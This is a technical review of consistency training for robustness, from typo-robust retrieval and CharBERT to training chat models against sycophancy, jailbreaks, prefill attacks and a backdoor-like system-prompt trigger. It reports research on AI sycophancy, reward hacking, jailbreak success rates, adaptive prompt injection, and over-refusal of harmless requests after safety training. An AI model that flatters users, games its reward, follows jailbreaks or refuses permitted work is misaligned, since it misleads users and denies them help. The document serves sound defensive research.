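Search engines receive many misspelled queries, and a correct ranking of passages does not depend on the spelling of the query. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) developed a consistency loss for this setting and called it self-teaching. It applies to dense retrievers, which convert queries and passages into vectors and use them to score how well each passage matches a query. If s(q, d) is the score of passage d for query q, the scores become probabilities over a set of candidate passages:

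P(d|q) = exp(s(q, d)) / Σ_k exp(s(q, d_k))

The ordinary loss trains the retriever to give a high probability to the relevant passage. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) describes self-teaching, which adds a KL loss between the probabilities for the clean and misspelled queries. The clean query provides the target, according to *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022). Both queries use the same candidate passages, so their tokens don't need to be aligned.

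The target also contains more information than a label. Suppose the clean query gives three passages probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A label identifies only the first as relevant, while the KL loss also trains the retriever to rank the second above the third when the query contains a typo.

*On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* describes self-teaching combined with CharacterBERT, an encoder that builds word representations from characters, as the best dense retrieval method for typos at the time. That combination changes both the encoder and the loss, so its success does not show how much self-teaching contributed. Later work, such as *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024), has also used contrastive losses, which pull matching queries or passages together and push others apart, much like the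 triplet loss.

### Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning

Consistency losses have also helped a generative language model, although the best-documented test changed words instead of individual characters. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to interpret requests to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model had to generate the intent, setting an alarm, and label "five am" as a time and "this week" as a date, a task called slot filling.

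The researchers altered requests by replacing words with sound-alikes, replacing words with synonyms, or paraphrasing the whole request. Some of the sound-alikes resemble misspellings. When "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", the model looked for an email contact called "mi moore" instead of trying to turn up the lights. Training with the new method, PPCL, corrected this mistake.

PPCL minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

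L = λ_1·L_clean + λ_2·L_altered + λ_3·L_JS

The first two terms measure errors against the correct output for the clean and altered requests. The third is the JS divergence between the model's next-token predictions for the two requests, averaged over the positions in the output. Paraphrases can lead to outputs of different lengths, so for these PPCL averages each request's predictions over all positions before comparing them. This is a weaker test of consistency because averaging discards word order. If one output contained "date" followed by "time" and the other had them in reverse order, the averages could be identical and the third term zero.

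The table shows the drop in performance on altered requests, as a percentage of the score on clean ones, for MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants. The last column uses over 50,000 additional altered requests, and the three before it use 3,000 to 6,000.

| Alteration and task | Clean training | JS loss only | Labelled altered text | PPCL | More labelled altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
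| Sound-alikes, intent | 16.7 | 15.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Sound-alikes, slots | 40.8 | 32.8 | 18.4 | 15.4 | 19.7 |
| Synonyms, intent | 13.9 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Synonyms, slots | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Paraphrases, intent | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Paraphrases, slots | 16.1 | 15.1 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

The JS loss did little by itself, removing an average of 9% of the drop for intents and 15% for slots. It helped more when combined with labelled altered text, raising the share of the drop removed from 46% with labels alone to 59% for intents, and from 49% to 69% for slots. PPCL matched or beat the much larger set of labelled requests in five of the six rows.

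The benefit of adding the JS loss varied between datasets. For slots in paraphrased requests, it reduced the drop from 9.0% to 3.2% on ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, but only from 29.0% to 28.5% on SNIPS, a collection of assistant requests. Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights separately for each dataset, so a developer might need to do the same.

In the NAT experiments, by contrast, a consistency loss without labels for noisy text achieved most of the available benefit. The smaller size of JS, the nature of the alterations, and the short final stage of PPCL training (two passes through the data) may each be part of the reason, but the studies differ too much to identify the cause.

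A model can have a smaller relative drop and still be less accurate. A model that falls from 90 to 81 drops by 10%, while one that falls from 80 to 76 drops by only 5% but is less accurate on both clean and perturbed text. Qiang and colleagues report the drop after PPCL training without the clean scores, so their results do not show whether the training reduced performance on clean text.

Published tests of such a loss on character edits in newer generative models are hard to find. Typos remain a problem for these models. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that training models to follow instructions improved their scores on clean text but may have made them more vulnerable to typos. The most closely related work on chat models trains them to respond consistently to altered prompts, but the alterations are mostly not misspellings.

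### CharBERT and noisy language modelling

A model can also learn to handle misspellings by restoring the original words. This is a denoising objective, and *CharBERT* uses a version called noisy language modelling. A program drops, adds or swaps characters in some words, and the model predicts each original word w_i from the altered text x′:

L_noisy = −Σ_i log P(w_i | x′)

Training the model to identify the intended word requires only one pass, over the altered text, while a consistency loss also requires a pass over the original. The model cannot succeed by ignoring its input, because different misspellings require different answers. However, this objective does not directly train the model to answer a later question about the altered text as it would for the original.

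CharBERT adds a character channel to BERT. A small recurrent network reads the characters in both directions and produces a vector for each token. After every BERT layer, another component combines these vectors with the ordinary token vectors and then separates them again. The model restores misspelled words from the character channel and predicts masked tokens from the token channel.

Ma and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In CoNLL-2003 it finds names, and in SQuAD 2.0 it finds an answer in a passage or recognises that there is none. The program altered about half the words in the first two tasks and 23% in SQuAD, where it changed only the questions. It chose the edits at random, so the tests measure robustness to noise, although Ma and colleagues call them attacks. AdvBERT is a BERT model that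 received additional training on misspelled text, with the same data and number of steps as CharBERT.

| Model | QNLI, clean | QNLI, misspelled | Names, clean | Names, misspelled | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 63.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 50.1 |
| AdvBERT | 90.8 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| CharBERT | 91.7 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 56.3 |

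The QNLI figures are accuracies and the others are F1 scores. CharBERT did best in every column, but it had two advantages over BERT besides the new objective: about 5 million parameters on top of BERT's 110 million, and 320,000 extra training steps.

Removing parts of CharBERT gives a better estimate of the objective's contribution. Without the noisy language modelling objective, accuracy on misspelled QNLI fell from 80.1 to 68.3. The objective therefore accounts for 11.8 of the 16.7 points that CharBERT gained over BERT, and the character channel and extra training account for the other 4.9. On clean text, removing the objective lowered scores by 0.3 points each on QNLI and SQuAD and by 0.1 on names. Removing the component that combines the two channels lowered them by 0.8, 1.8 and 0.5 points respectively, so the architecture mattered more for performance on clean text than the objective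 did.

Even the 11.8 points may overstate the value of restoring words, because removing the objective also removed the misspellings from training. AdvBERT, which trained on misspellings without this objective, reached 75.8, only 4.3 points below CharBERT, and that gap also includes the effect of the character channel. Adding noisy language modelling to an ordinary BERT would separate the two effects, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

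The CharBERT paper tested whether the model's robustness came from keeping its internal states the same when words were misspelled. It compared each word's final state in the clean text with its final state in the misspelled text, on a scale where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.061 for BERT, 0.041 for AdvBERT and 0.099 for CharBERT. The most robust model, CharBERT, had the least consistent states, with most of the difference at the misspelled words. The measure uses only the first token of each word, which may exaggerate some changes, but the results suggest that a model can answer consistently without representing clean and misspelled words in the same way.

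## Consistency training of chat models on altered prompts

Consistency training of chat models has mostly dealt with text added to a prompt, not with changed characters. The added text may be a user's mistaken opinion, which can lead the model to agree with the user (sycophancy). It may also be a jailbreak, such as a fictional setting placed around a harmful request. The original request is called the clean prompt, and the version with added text is called the wrapped prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to treat both prompts alike.

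### BCT: training on the model's own clean answers

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced to reduce sycophancy and similar biases, works on the model's answers:

1. The model answers each clean prompt before training starts.
2. A program pairs that answer with the wrapped version of the prompt.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer after the wrapped prompt.

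If x′ is the wrapped prompt and y_1, y_2, … are the tokens of the clean answer, the loss is:

L_BCT = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x′, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it must be Sydney. The model answered "Canberra" to the plain question but gives that word a probability of only 0.3 on this prompt, which adds 1.20 to the loss. A probability of 0.9 would add 0.11.

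The BCT loss, averaged over answers sampled from the original model, equals the KL divergence between the original model's predictions on the clean prompt and the trained model's predictions on the wrapped prompt, plus a constant. BCT is therefore a consistency loss with a target that stays fixed during training.

### ACT: matching internal states

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the network updates at each token position. Let h_(l,t) be that vector at layer l and position t, and h⁰_(l,t) the same vector in the original model. With N pairs of layer and position, the loss is:

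L_ACT = (1/N) Σ_(l,t) ‖h_(l,t)(x′) − h⁰_(l,t)(x)‖²

With a stop-gradient on the clean states, training only moves the states for the wrapped prompt.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching states would help by copying the clean states into a model while it read the wrapped prompt. With this change, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, resisted a wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying the states at a single layer raised the share only to 65%, so the loss covers every layer.

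Matching every token position made training diverge, so ACT compares only the shared suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the ends of the two prompts. This suffix includes the request itself if the added text comes before it. If the added text comes after the request, little remains except the end of the chat template, the fixed text between the user's message and the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that this is the usual case. A few template tokens can still be enough to train on, because a left-to-right model's states at those positions depend on the whole prompt.

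### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only training pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, on two sets of attacks (ClearHarm and WildguardTest) and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest and WildJailbreak).

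| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest attacks that succeeded | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| An older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Preference training | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

Preference training raises the probability of the clean answer relative to the answer the model gave to the wrapped prompt. The older model was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

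Averaged over the benchmarks, attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time against the untrained model, which answered 93.8% of the harmless requests. BCT reduced the attack success rate to 5.7%, but the model then answered only 75.5% of the harmless requests. With ACT, the two rates were 38.1% and 88.3%. The harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so ACT's eight-point drop on XSTest amounts to seven requests. The 95% interval for BCT's average answer rate on harmless requests is 66.5% to 83.8%, still well below the untrained model's rate.

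Separate training against sycophancy changed Gemini less. The model already resisted 86.0% of wrong suggestions before this training, and the rate rose to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT. Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve, and its resistance rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT. Its MMLU accuracy also rose slightly, from 81.4% to 82.3% with BCT and 83.3% with ACT.

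Training Gemini on its own answers preserved its knowledge in the sycophancy experiments. When Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiments, the BCT model scored 85.4% and the one trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers 84.9%. If the untrained model's score of 90.3% comes from the same version of the test, jailbreak training lowered accuracy by about five points with either set of answers.

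### Over-refusal

Refusals of harmless requests after BCT are a predictable result of the training data. Every jailbreak example had a refusal as its target, and no example penalised the model for refusing harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. A model could therefore reduce the loss by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak, such as any request set in a story.

Whether the increase in needless refusals is acceptable depends on the ratio of harmless requests to attacks. If harmless requests of this kind outnumber attacks ten to one, BCT would cause about 3.5 needless refusals for each additional attack it stopped. The test prompts were chosen because they look harmful, so needless refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use.

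The trade-off also depends on the training settings, which Irpan and colleagues chose using a score that combined safety and helpfulness. Models trained with some milder settings refused fewer harmless requests but stopped fewer attacks. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT reduced attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% without changing the XSTest score of 93.0%, though the WildJailbreak score fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. Irpan and colleagues expect that also training on harmless requests that look harmful would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this.

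Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, add a second loss on harmless prompts:

L = L_harmful + λ·L_benign

In L_benign, the two prompts are identical, so the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour. They report that this recovers lost performance, especially for BCT. But their harmless prompts are ordinary instructions, so training on them may do little to stop the model from refusing requests that only resemble attacks.

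### Similar answers from different internal states

Irpan and colleagues found that training Gemma 3 4B with BCT increased the distance between its internal states for clean and wrapped prompts. ACT barely reduced BCT's loss, yet both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. CharBERT showed a similar pattern with misspellings. A model trained with BCT may therefore keep information about the alteration that a detector could use.

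When Gemini was trained on both losses together, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as with BCT alone. ACT's loss had a weight of only 0.0001, so BCT may have dominated the training, and the result is weak evidence that combining the losses cannot help.

### Matching other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced two more losses on internal states. MLPCT compares the states inside each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately. It minimises the average of 1 − cos(m, m⁰), where m is a state for the wrapped prompt and m⁰ is the matching state for the clean prompt. AttCT compares attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The weights at one position add up to 1, so AttCT can compare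 them with JS divergence.

They also applied consistency training to four new problems:

- facts about a person in the prompt that lead the model to adopt that person's identity and views
- prefill attacks, which put the first words of a compliant answer into the model's reply
- repeated rejection of the model's answers, which can make some models produce increasingly distressed replies
- harmful behaviour that a model has learned to show only after a particular system prompt

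The best method depended heavily on the problem. The table gives results for sycophancy and two of the new problems:

| Training | Sycophancy remaining | Extra compliance caused by prefills | Highly distressed replies after 20 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52% | 62% |
| BCT | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| ACT | 4% | 50% | 90% |
| AttCT | 2% | 46% | 85% |
| MLPCT | 19% | tested only with BCT | 89% |

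The sycophancy column shows how much a user's suggestion still influenced the answer relative to the untrained model, averaged over five models. The other two columns come from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, respectively.

These models process text from left to right, so adding a prefill after the prompt doesn't change the prompt's internal states, and a loss that compares only those states provides no training signal. BCT works because it trains the predictions that follow the prefill. In the rejection experiment, most of the conversation had no counterpart in the clean prompt, and Gautam and colleagues suggest that this left the internal losses without a useful target.

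Three models gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the system prompt from their harmful fine-tuning was present. BCT on fewer than 200 answers that each model had given without the prompt reduced this rate to almost zero, and also worked on most paraphrases of the prompt. The prompt acts much like a backdoor trigger, so the result suggests a way to disable a known trigger without retraining the model from scratch.

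Some training had side effects. MLPCT stopped the model from adopting an identity, but the model's average alignment score with facts about harmless historical figures fell from 90 to 60 out of 100. AttCT reduced average attack success on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training. Sycophancy training changed MMLU accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on repeated rejections reduced it by 1 to 4 points.

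Gautam and colleagues also report that BCT training on repeated rejections made Gemma-3-27B easier to jailbreak, but the evidence is contradictory. The figure 0.87 is the attack success rate on ClearHarm in the main text but the refusal rate in the appendix.

### Disagreement over BCT and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues reported that BCT reduced attack success by 65 points for Gemma 3 27B, but Gautam and colleagues later found almost no change for the same model. In their experiments, attack success on ClearHarm was 49% before training and 51% after. The two teams used different training requests, jailbreaks and fine-tuning methods, and it is unclear which difference matters.

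Shah and colleagues tested five newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. They also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. ACT resisted prompt injection by this adaptive attacker better than BCT on every model except Phi-4-reasoning, though neither protected Gemma-4-E4B well. On GPT-OSS-20B, one fixed set of injections succeeded 4.4% of the time with BCT and 29.6% with ACT, but adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT.

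ACT also did better than BCT against adaptive jailbreaks, keeping attack success near zero on three of the five models. This may be because BCT trains on long passages of reasoning, while ACT's loss covers only about six template tokens just before the answer. Both methods kept MMLU accuracy within a few points of the untrained models', but MMLU does not measure needless refusals.

### When the clean answer is wrong

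Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, because the loss trains the model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the clean one, even when the clean response is unsafe. They avoided this by removing examples with unsafe clean responses, which requires a way to recognise such responses.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the warning on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and BCT by 10.0. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, while BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, so BCT's average increase is less certain.

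The same methods greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. ACT lowered the rate by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Copying clean behaviour does not by itself explain why sycophancy rose while reward hacking fell. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it takes much the same form across prompts, while reward hacking varies and is easier to disrupt. The increase in sycophancy was also concentrated in models without instruction tuning. Across the consistency methods they tested on Llama, it averaged 19.8 points in those models and was close to zero in instruction-tuned ones.

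The model's answer to the clean prompt can also be wrong. If it answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, BCT trains it to keep giving that answer when a user correctly suggests Canberra. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found many such cases in their training data. A hint named the correct answer in 239 of 1,213 questions, and Gemma-2-2B's clean answer was wrong on 144 of those 239.

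Gemma and Llama were trained with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT. RMCT is a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model for choosing a hinted answer as often with the hint as without it. On questions that the models got wrong without help, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give hints less weight but not to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

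RMCT also shows how a consistency score can mislead. After RMCT training, Gemma chose answer D on 54% of questions that contained no hint. A model that prefers D regardless of the question appears to resist hints for the other letters, much as a classifier appears consistent when its predictions are uninformative.

### From added wording to changed characters

Applying BCT to misspellings would not require changing its loss. A misspelled prompt would replace the wrapped one, and the clean answer would remain the target. ACT's shared suffix would also work, but it would cover only the text after the last misspelling. Gautam and colleagues align tokens by character position, which would also cover the unaltered words between misspellings. Words before the first misspelling would contribute little, since a left-to-right model processes them before it reaches any change.

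The results transfer less well to misspelled prompts. A wrapped prompt often contains the whole request, so the model can succeed by ignoring the added text. A misspelling damages part of the request itself, so the model has to work out the intended word. Training a model to ignore an opinion or a fictional setting gives it no practice at recovering misspelled words.

The position of alterations also matters, because typos can occur anywhere in a prompt. Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. When they compared hints of similar initial strength, ACT removed 82% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for hints placed after them. Consistency training on misspellings should therefore spread them across the whole prompt.

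The risk of over-refusal would depend on which requests are in the training set. If it contained only harmful requests with disguised words, every target would be a refusal, and the model might start refusing harmless messages that contain typos. Including misspelled harmless requests, with their normal answers as targets, would penalise the model for refusing because of typos.

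## Combining detection and consistency in one model

A developer may want one model to answer a misspelled request normally and also report the misspelling. How much the detection and consistency losses conflict depends mostly on which part of the network each one acts on.

### The limit on a detector

Let P be the distribution of internal states that the model produces for clean texts, and Q the distribution for altered ones. If a detector flags every state in a region A, it catches a share Q(A) of the altered texts and wrongly flags a share P(A) of the clean ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is:

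½[Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)]

The total variation distance d is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all regions A, so balanced accuracy is at most (1 + d)/2.

If every altered text produces the same state as its clean version, d is 0, and a detector that uses only those states can't exceed 50% balanced accuracy. With d = 0.1, the limit is 55%, and a detector that flags 1% of clean texts can catch at most 11% of altered ones. These limits don't apply to a detector that also uses the text itself.

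Consistency losses often penalise the distance between states, but a small distance does not imply a small d. If every clean state lies at 0 along one direction and every altered state lies at 0.01, their squared distance is only 0.0001, yet a cut-off at 0.005 separates them perfectly.

A detector's Lipschitz constant K limits how fast its score f can change:

|f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ K‖h − h′‖

If clean and altered states are ε apart on average, their detector scores can still differ by up to Kε on average, where K is the detector's Lipschitz constant. For a linear detector with score w·h + b, K is the length of w, so training can raise K by making the weights larger.

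A high K also amplifies ordinary variation between texts, so the shift has to be large relative to that variation. If the states in both groups are normally distributed along one direction, with means δ apart and the same standard deviation σ, the best balanced accuracy along that direction is Φ(δ/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This accuracy is 69% for a shift of one standard deviation and 52% for a shift of a tenth of one.

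### Using a discriminator to erase the difference

Adversarial stability training, the translation method of Cheng and colleagues, trains an encoder to make a discriminator fail. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an encoder state came from a clean sentence, G the encoder, x the clean sentence and x′ the altered one, the loss is:

L_inv = −log D(G(x)) − log(1 − D(G(x′)))

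The discriminator's weights change to reduce the adversarial loss. The program multiplies the gradient by −1 before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder's weights change to increase that loss. An ordinary detection loss would give the encoder the same gradient without the change of sign. If a model used both losses with equal coefficients and identical discriminators, their effects on the encoder would cancel out.

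With an ideal discriminator, L_inv equals 2 log 2 − 2·JS(P, Q), where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of states. Training therefore pushes the encoder to make the distributions identical, at which point the loss is 1.39. Real discriminators are not ideal, so a stronger one trained later might still detect a difference between the distributions.

The discriminator classifies each sentence without comparing it with its altered copy, so an encoder could fool it by giving an altered sentence the state of an unrelated clean sentence. The translation loss on the altered sentence discourages this, because the state still has to lead to the right translation.

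Cheng and colleagues started from a model that could already translate. They either replaced a fifth of the words with others that had similar vectors, or added random noise to every word vector. They report better translations and greater robustness for Chinese to English, English to German and English to French. *Breaking the Data Barrier* (2019) applies the same idea to speech translation. Its discriminator compares the encoder's states for automatic and manual transcripts, so the alterations are real speech recognition errors.

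### Designs that ease the conflict

The simplest design applies the consistency loss only to the model's outputs. With two classes and a linear output layer, the prediction depends only on the difference between the class scores, which is a single linear combination of the numbers in the state. If the state has 768 numbers, clean and altered texts can differ in the other 767 directions and still receive the same prediction. A language model's output layer constrains the state more because it scores tens of thousands of tokens. Equal next-token predictions nearly fix the final-layer state at that position, but the states in earlier layers and at the prompt's tokens can still differ.

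The results for BCT and CharBERT somewhat support this design, since both improved robustness without making internal states more alike. Neither experiment tested whether a detector could use the remaining differences.

A detector can also read an early layer while the consistency loss acts on later ones. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer below, so the later layers as a whole cannot contain information about an alteration that the early layers lack. Early detection should work well for misspellings, since the model receives "musuem" as unusual tokens. It works less well for replaced words, because recognising that "opened" is wrong in "The pilot opened the plane" requires context that the network may combine only in later layers. Limiting ACT to later layers might weaken it, since copying clean states at a single layer worked less well than copying them at all layers.

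Using a separate encoder for detection, such as ELECTRA, avoids the conflict between the two losses because they train different weights. The developer can also update the chat model without retraining the detector.

CharBERT has two channels, so one possible compromise is to have the detector read the character channel and apply the consistency loss to the token channel. But CharBERT mixes the channels after every layer, so the consistency loss would also affect the character channel unless a stop-gradient blocked it there. Ma and colleagues did not train CharBERT with a detector or a consistency loss, so this design is untested.

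### Balancing the losses

Loss weights, such as ELECTRA's 50 and ACT's 0.0001, rarely transfer between methods, because they depend on the scale of each loss and on whether the program adds or averages that loss's terms.

Comparing gradients on the shared weights is more informative. Let g_d and g_c be the gradients of the detection and consistency losses, a and b their weights, and η the learning rate. Ignoring the language-modelling loss, one small training step changes the detection loss by about:

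−η(a‖g_d‖² + b·g_d·g_c)

If the detection and consistency gradients point in partly opposite directions, a training step can make detection worse even as the total loss falls. With a cosine of −0.5 between them, this happens once the weighted consistency gradient is more than twice as long as the weighted detection gradient.

Training can also choose the weights. Li, Wan and Paetzold (2026), in *MELD*, do this for four classification losses by learning a number s_t for each loss L_t:

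L_cls = Σ_t [e^(−s_t)·L_t + s_t/2]

Without the second term, training could reduce the total by shrinking every weight towards zero. For a given L_t, the best weight is 1/(2L_t), so a loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 10.

This rule is risky for a consistency loss, which can approach zero because the predictions have become uninformative. The rule would then increase the loss's weight and make the problem worse. Li and colleagues avoid this by fixing the weight of their consistency loss at 1.

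### Training order and signs of failure

One option is to finish consistency training, freeze the model, and then train a detector on its states. The detector cannot damage the model's consistency, but it can use only the information about alterations that remains in those states. Training the detector first is riskier, because consistency training may then change the states the detector relies on. Joint training trains the model to preserve information about alterations, but requires balancing the losses.

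The definitions of the losses suggest how to interpret training curves:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss falls while detection loss rises to the level of constant guessing | Clean and altered states have merged | Train a new detector on the frozen states |
| Consistency loss nears zero while task loss rises | Predictions have become uninformative | Lower b and measure clean accuracy |
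| Detection loss falls but consistency loss stays high | Detection dominates, or the edits destroy too much information | Train briefly with a = 0 |
| The two losses repeatedly move in opposite directions | Their gradients conflict | Measure the cosine on shared weights |
| Both losses fall, but only on familiar kinds of edit | The model has learned quirks of the editing program | Test on held-out kinds of edit |
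| Adversarial loss settles near 1.39 | The states match, or the discriminator is too weak | Train a stronger discriminator on the frozen encoder |

A detector that always predicts the overall rate of alteration has a loss of 0.69 on whole-text labels when half the texts are altered, and 0.42 per token when 15% of tokens are altered. A detection loss of 0.42 may therefore look respectable even if the detector has learned only how common alterations are.

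### CLINE: a detector with a contrastive loss

CLINE is the closest tested combination of the two kinds of training. Wang and colleagues designed it after a pilot experiment with FreeLB, a method that adds small, damaging changes to word vectors during training while keeping the label fixed. They tested the FreeLB-trained models on adversarial examples, in which a program had replaced important words with similar ones without changing the correct answer. They also used contrast sets, in which people had made small edits that did change the correct answer.

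| Model and data | Adversarial, ordinary training | Adversarial, FreeLB | Contrast set, ordinary training | Contrast set, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 88.7 | 91.9 | 89.8 | 87.7 |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6 | 56.1 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 93.9 | 95.2 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

On IMDb film reviews, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on adversarial examples by 3.2 points but lowered it by 2.1 points on examples whose meaning had changed. RoBERTa's accuracy on these examples also fell, but by much less. A consistency loss could carry the same risk, because it shares FreeLB's assumption that small changes preserve the answer.

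CLINE addresses this by training on both kinds of change. It combines the masked-token loss, replaced token detection and a contrastive loss, with weights learned during training. The contrastive loss compares each sentence with its synonym copy and its antonym copy. If s_syn and s_ant measure how similar the original's vector is to those of the two copies, the loss for one sentence is:

L_contrast = log(1 + exp(s_ant − s_syn))

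The contrastive loss is 0.69 when the original, the synonym copy and the antonym copy all have the same vector, and 0.05 when the synonym copy's similarity to the original is higher than the antonym copy's by 3. The synonym copy only has to be closer to the original than the antonym copy is, so its vector can differ from the original's. The contrastive loss also acts on a special token that represents the whole sentence, while the detector reads each token's state. Both choices allow the model to keep information about replacements.

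Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa for another 30,000 steps, on up to 3.9 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned both the original RoBERTa and the further-trained model on four tasks. "Both correct" is the share of examples for which a model answered the original and its edited versions correctly.

| Data | Original, RoBERTa | Original, CLINE | Contrast set, RoBERTa | Contrast set, CLINE | Both correct, RoBERTa | Both correct, CLINE |
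|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 80.6 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 72.2 |
| BoolQ | 69.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| SNLI | 90.8 | 91.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 67.8 | 69.2 |

CLINE gained an average of 1.6 points on the contrast sets and 1.7 on the original questions. Much of the improvement may therefore be general rather than due to a special sensitivity to changed meaning.

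PERSPECTRUM, a dataset for judging whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, gives better evidence of sensitivity to meaning. When an edit reverses the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets exactly one right. Assuming each original has one edited counterpart, this happened in 29% of pairs for RoBERTa and 17% for CLINE. CLINE changed its answer more often when the meaning changed, but it also got both versions wrong more often.

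On four sets of adversarial examples, CLINE beat RoBERTa by an average of only 0.5 points, while FreeLB improved RoBERTa by 1.8. Combining CLINE with FreeLB gave the best scores, averaging 0.8 points above RoBERTa with FreeLB. The contrast-set results for CLINE do not include this combination, so the combination may have the same weakness seen in the pilot.

### Does extra training explain CLINE's gains?

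RoBERTa did not receive the additional 30,000 steps, so the main comparison cannot separate the new losses from extra training. The ablation, in which Wang and colleagues changed parts of CLINE, helps somewhat:

| Version | PERSPECTRUM, contrast set | PERSPECTRUM, both correct | BoolQ, contrast set | BoolQ, both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINE | 80.2 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 47.8 |
| Without replaced token detection | 78.3 | 68.9 | 63.0 | 46.6 |
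| Random sentences instead of antonym copies | 78.2 | 65.9 | 61.8 | 44.5 |
| RoBERTa | 78.8 | 65.0 | 60.6 | 43.9 |

The version with random sentences comes closest to controlling for extra training, assuming it trained for as long as CLINE. On the contrast sets, it scored 0.6 points below RoBERTa for PERSPECTRUM and 1.2 points above it for BoolQ, where CLINE gained 3.3 points. Extra training therefore probably doesn't explain most of CLINE's improvement on these two datasets. The evidence is still weak, because Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its score on the contrast test set. This can inflate scores and makes differences of one or two points hard to trust.

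Removing replaced token detection lowered all four scores, so detection training helped here instead of interfering with the contrastive loss. The ablation did not test the model without the contrastive loss, and the results do not include the detector's accuracy, so they cannot show whether the contrastive loss made replacements harder to detect.

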